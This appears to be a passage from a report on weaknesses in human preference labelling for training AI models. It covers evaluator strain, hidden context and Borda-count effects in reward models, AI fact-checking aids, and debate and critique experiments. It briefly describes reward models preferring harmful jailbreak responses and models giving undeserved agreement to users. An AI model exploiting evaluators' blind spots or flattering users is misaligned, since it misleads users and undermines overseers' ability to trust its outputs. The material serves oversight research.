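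The researchers suspect that evaluators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. They propose an audit to look for this. Developers who know which evaluator gave each label, and when, could check whether the preference grows with exposure to distressing material or changes during a work session. Outsiders could give a model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how much it validates the user's feelings before suggesting help.

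So far this is only a proposal, and most of the evidence about strain comes from people who label or remove harmful content, not from people who compare answers. The planned pilot would test three versions of an open model, but GPT-4o rated the newly generated preference pairs, so the pilot could check the measurements but couldn't show anything about human strain. The proposal does identify a weakness in the common practice of testing a reward model on labels held back from training, because the same strained evaluators may have given those labels too.

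### Evaluators who disagree for hidden reasons

A larger and more varied group of evaluators might include some who notice what the others miss. But pooling their labels can lose that information, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the evaluator is or their instructions.

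In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to 20% of users and −1 point to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2 points. But if each user answers honestly and correctly for themselves, only 20% of comparisons favour including it, so the reward model scores including it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

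The researchers prove that if evaluators compare all pairs of answers equally often, the pooled reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. It can even overrule a majority. Suppose evaluators rank three answers as follows:

| Share of evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | B | C |
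| 40% | B | C | A |
| 5% | A | C | B |
| 5% | C | B | A |

More than half of the evaluators put answer A first, and A beats each of the other two answers, B and C, 55% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, so B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and gets the highest score. If developers removed C from the data, A would score highest. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers evaluators compared.

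To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They then calculated

r² = variance of the answers' average scores / (that variance + average variance within each answer's range)

A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something the reward model cannot see. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some evaluators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Training on each kind of label separately gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, while training on the mixed labels, without marking which was which, gave 0.53. A second version of the method also gave a lower value for the mixed labels (0.41) than for helpfulness (0.63) or harmlessness (0.53) alone.

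The spread of scores can also help developers avoid answers that only some evaluators would approve of. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful response, and paired a harmful response with a safe one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The second version of their method did so 32.1% of the time, but only 13.4% when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

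This method finds disagreement, so it can reveal a problem that some evaluators notice but not a blind spot they all share. In the Pell Grant example, cautious scoring could also make matters worse, because it would use the low end of the range for the useful information, which would reflect the users who did not want it.

### Whether AI assistance helps

AI assistance could help evaluators who have too little time or knowledge to check an output. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. On its own, it was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the raters' majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised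 overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On those 280 sentences, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and selected evidence were right 79.3% and 64.0% of the time, though the second increase could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right (about 85%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. When raters saw only the evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

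In a later round, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. By then the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study collected 507 judgements from people without relevant expertise, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI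 adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Each condition had about 100 people, so the nine-point difference between the final results for debate and the single adviser could be due to chance.

When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts into majority votes, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Voting did little when most people started out wrong, so the debate probably produced most of the improvement.

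AI judges gained less. When they were assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Increasing panels from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, partly because judges tended to give in to the majority. Discussion did help seven-judge panels drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. Using different models therefore seems more useful than adding judges, although *When the Judge Changes* found that mixing models was not enough to make their errors independent.

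Not every study favours human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time. Debate rewards persuasion as well as truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks swayed people's verdicts whether or not the side using them was right.

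Having an AI critic point out flaws involves less showmanship than a debate, but the critic can be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but notes that critics can also invent problems. Evaluators who cannot judge the original work may also be unable to judge the criticism.

Evaluators may also trust an answer more after trying to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that an AI system was usually but not always right. Neither of the two simple forms of help they tested improved accuracy overall, although showing arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched the system's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

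The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists among its open questions a proposal to give confident evaluators' feedback more weight in training. Confidence was a useful guide among Carro and colleagues' debate judges, whose most confident verdicts were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But if people are confident because an answer sounds authoritative, the extra weight would strengthen the blind spot.

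### Choosing a remedy

Developers who suspect a flaw can find out why evaluators miss it by pointing it out to them in real preference pairs. They first reveal what the evaluators could not see and then, if the labels don't change, add an expert's explanation. About 200 independent labels give an 80% chance of detecting that evaluators prefer the flawed response 60% of the time, but detecting a 53% preference as reliably would take about 2,200. This costs little compared with labelling a full dataset, but it only tests for flaws that developers already suspect.

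If the new information changes the labels, the best remedy is to show it to all evaluators, as the white lines did for the robot hand. For funds, this means disclosing what they own and owe, and for advice, waiting for the outcome or simulating hindsight. If developers cannot show evaluators more, they can instead model what evaluators believe, but this requires knowing those beliefs. None of these remedies works well for a loss that has never happened or for effects that appear decades after a decision. Risk-sensitive training doesn't help either if the data contain no crash.

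If evaluators change their labels only after an explanation, they need more time, relevant expertise or better help. Jain and colleagues' results suggest first showing evaluators evidence without the AI's verdict, then checking regularly that the help still works. Experts can catch harmful medical advice that lay people miss. For work that no available expert can check, debate is the most promising of these options, but the gains so far are small. It is unclear whether they would persist through training, since the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had not learned to persuade these judges.

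Some evaluators will understand the flaw and still prefer the flawed response. Developers then need a different signal, such as whether the advice worked, or a penalty for undeserved agreement. A penalty works only if a detector can recognise the flaw. Even then, bias substitution can shift the problem to another feature. In personal disputes, the evaluators' preference could reflect their values rather than a mistake. Nobody has a technical remedy for that, because someone must first decide whose judgement should count.

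When the labels are right but the reward model rewards the wrong feature, developers can keep the same evaluators but need more comparison pairs in which the better answer lacks that feature.

Many developers will combine several remedies. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a simple calculation to show when this works. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. Expert reviewers, an AI critic and a benchmark could all accept the same harmful medical advice if they rely on the same outdated guideline.
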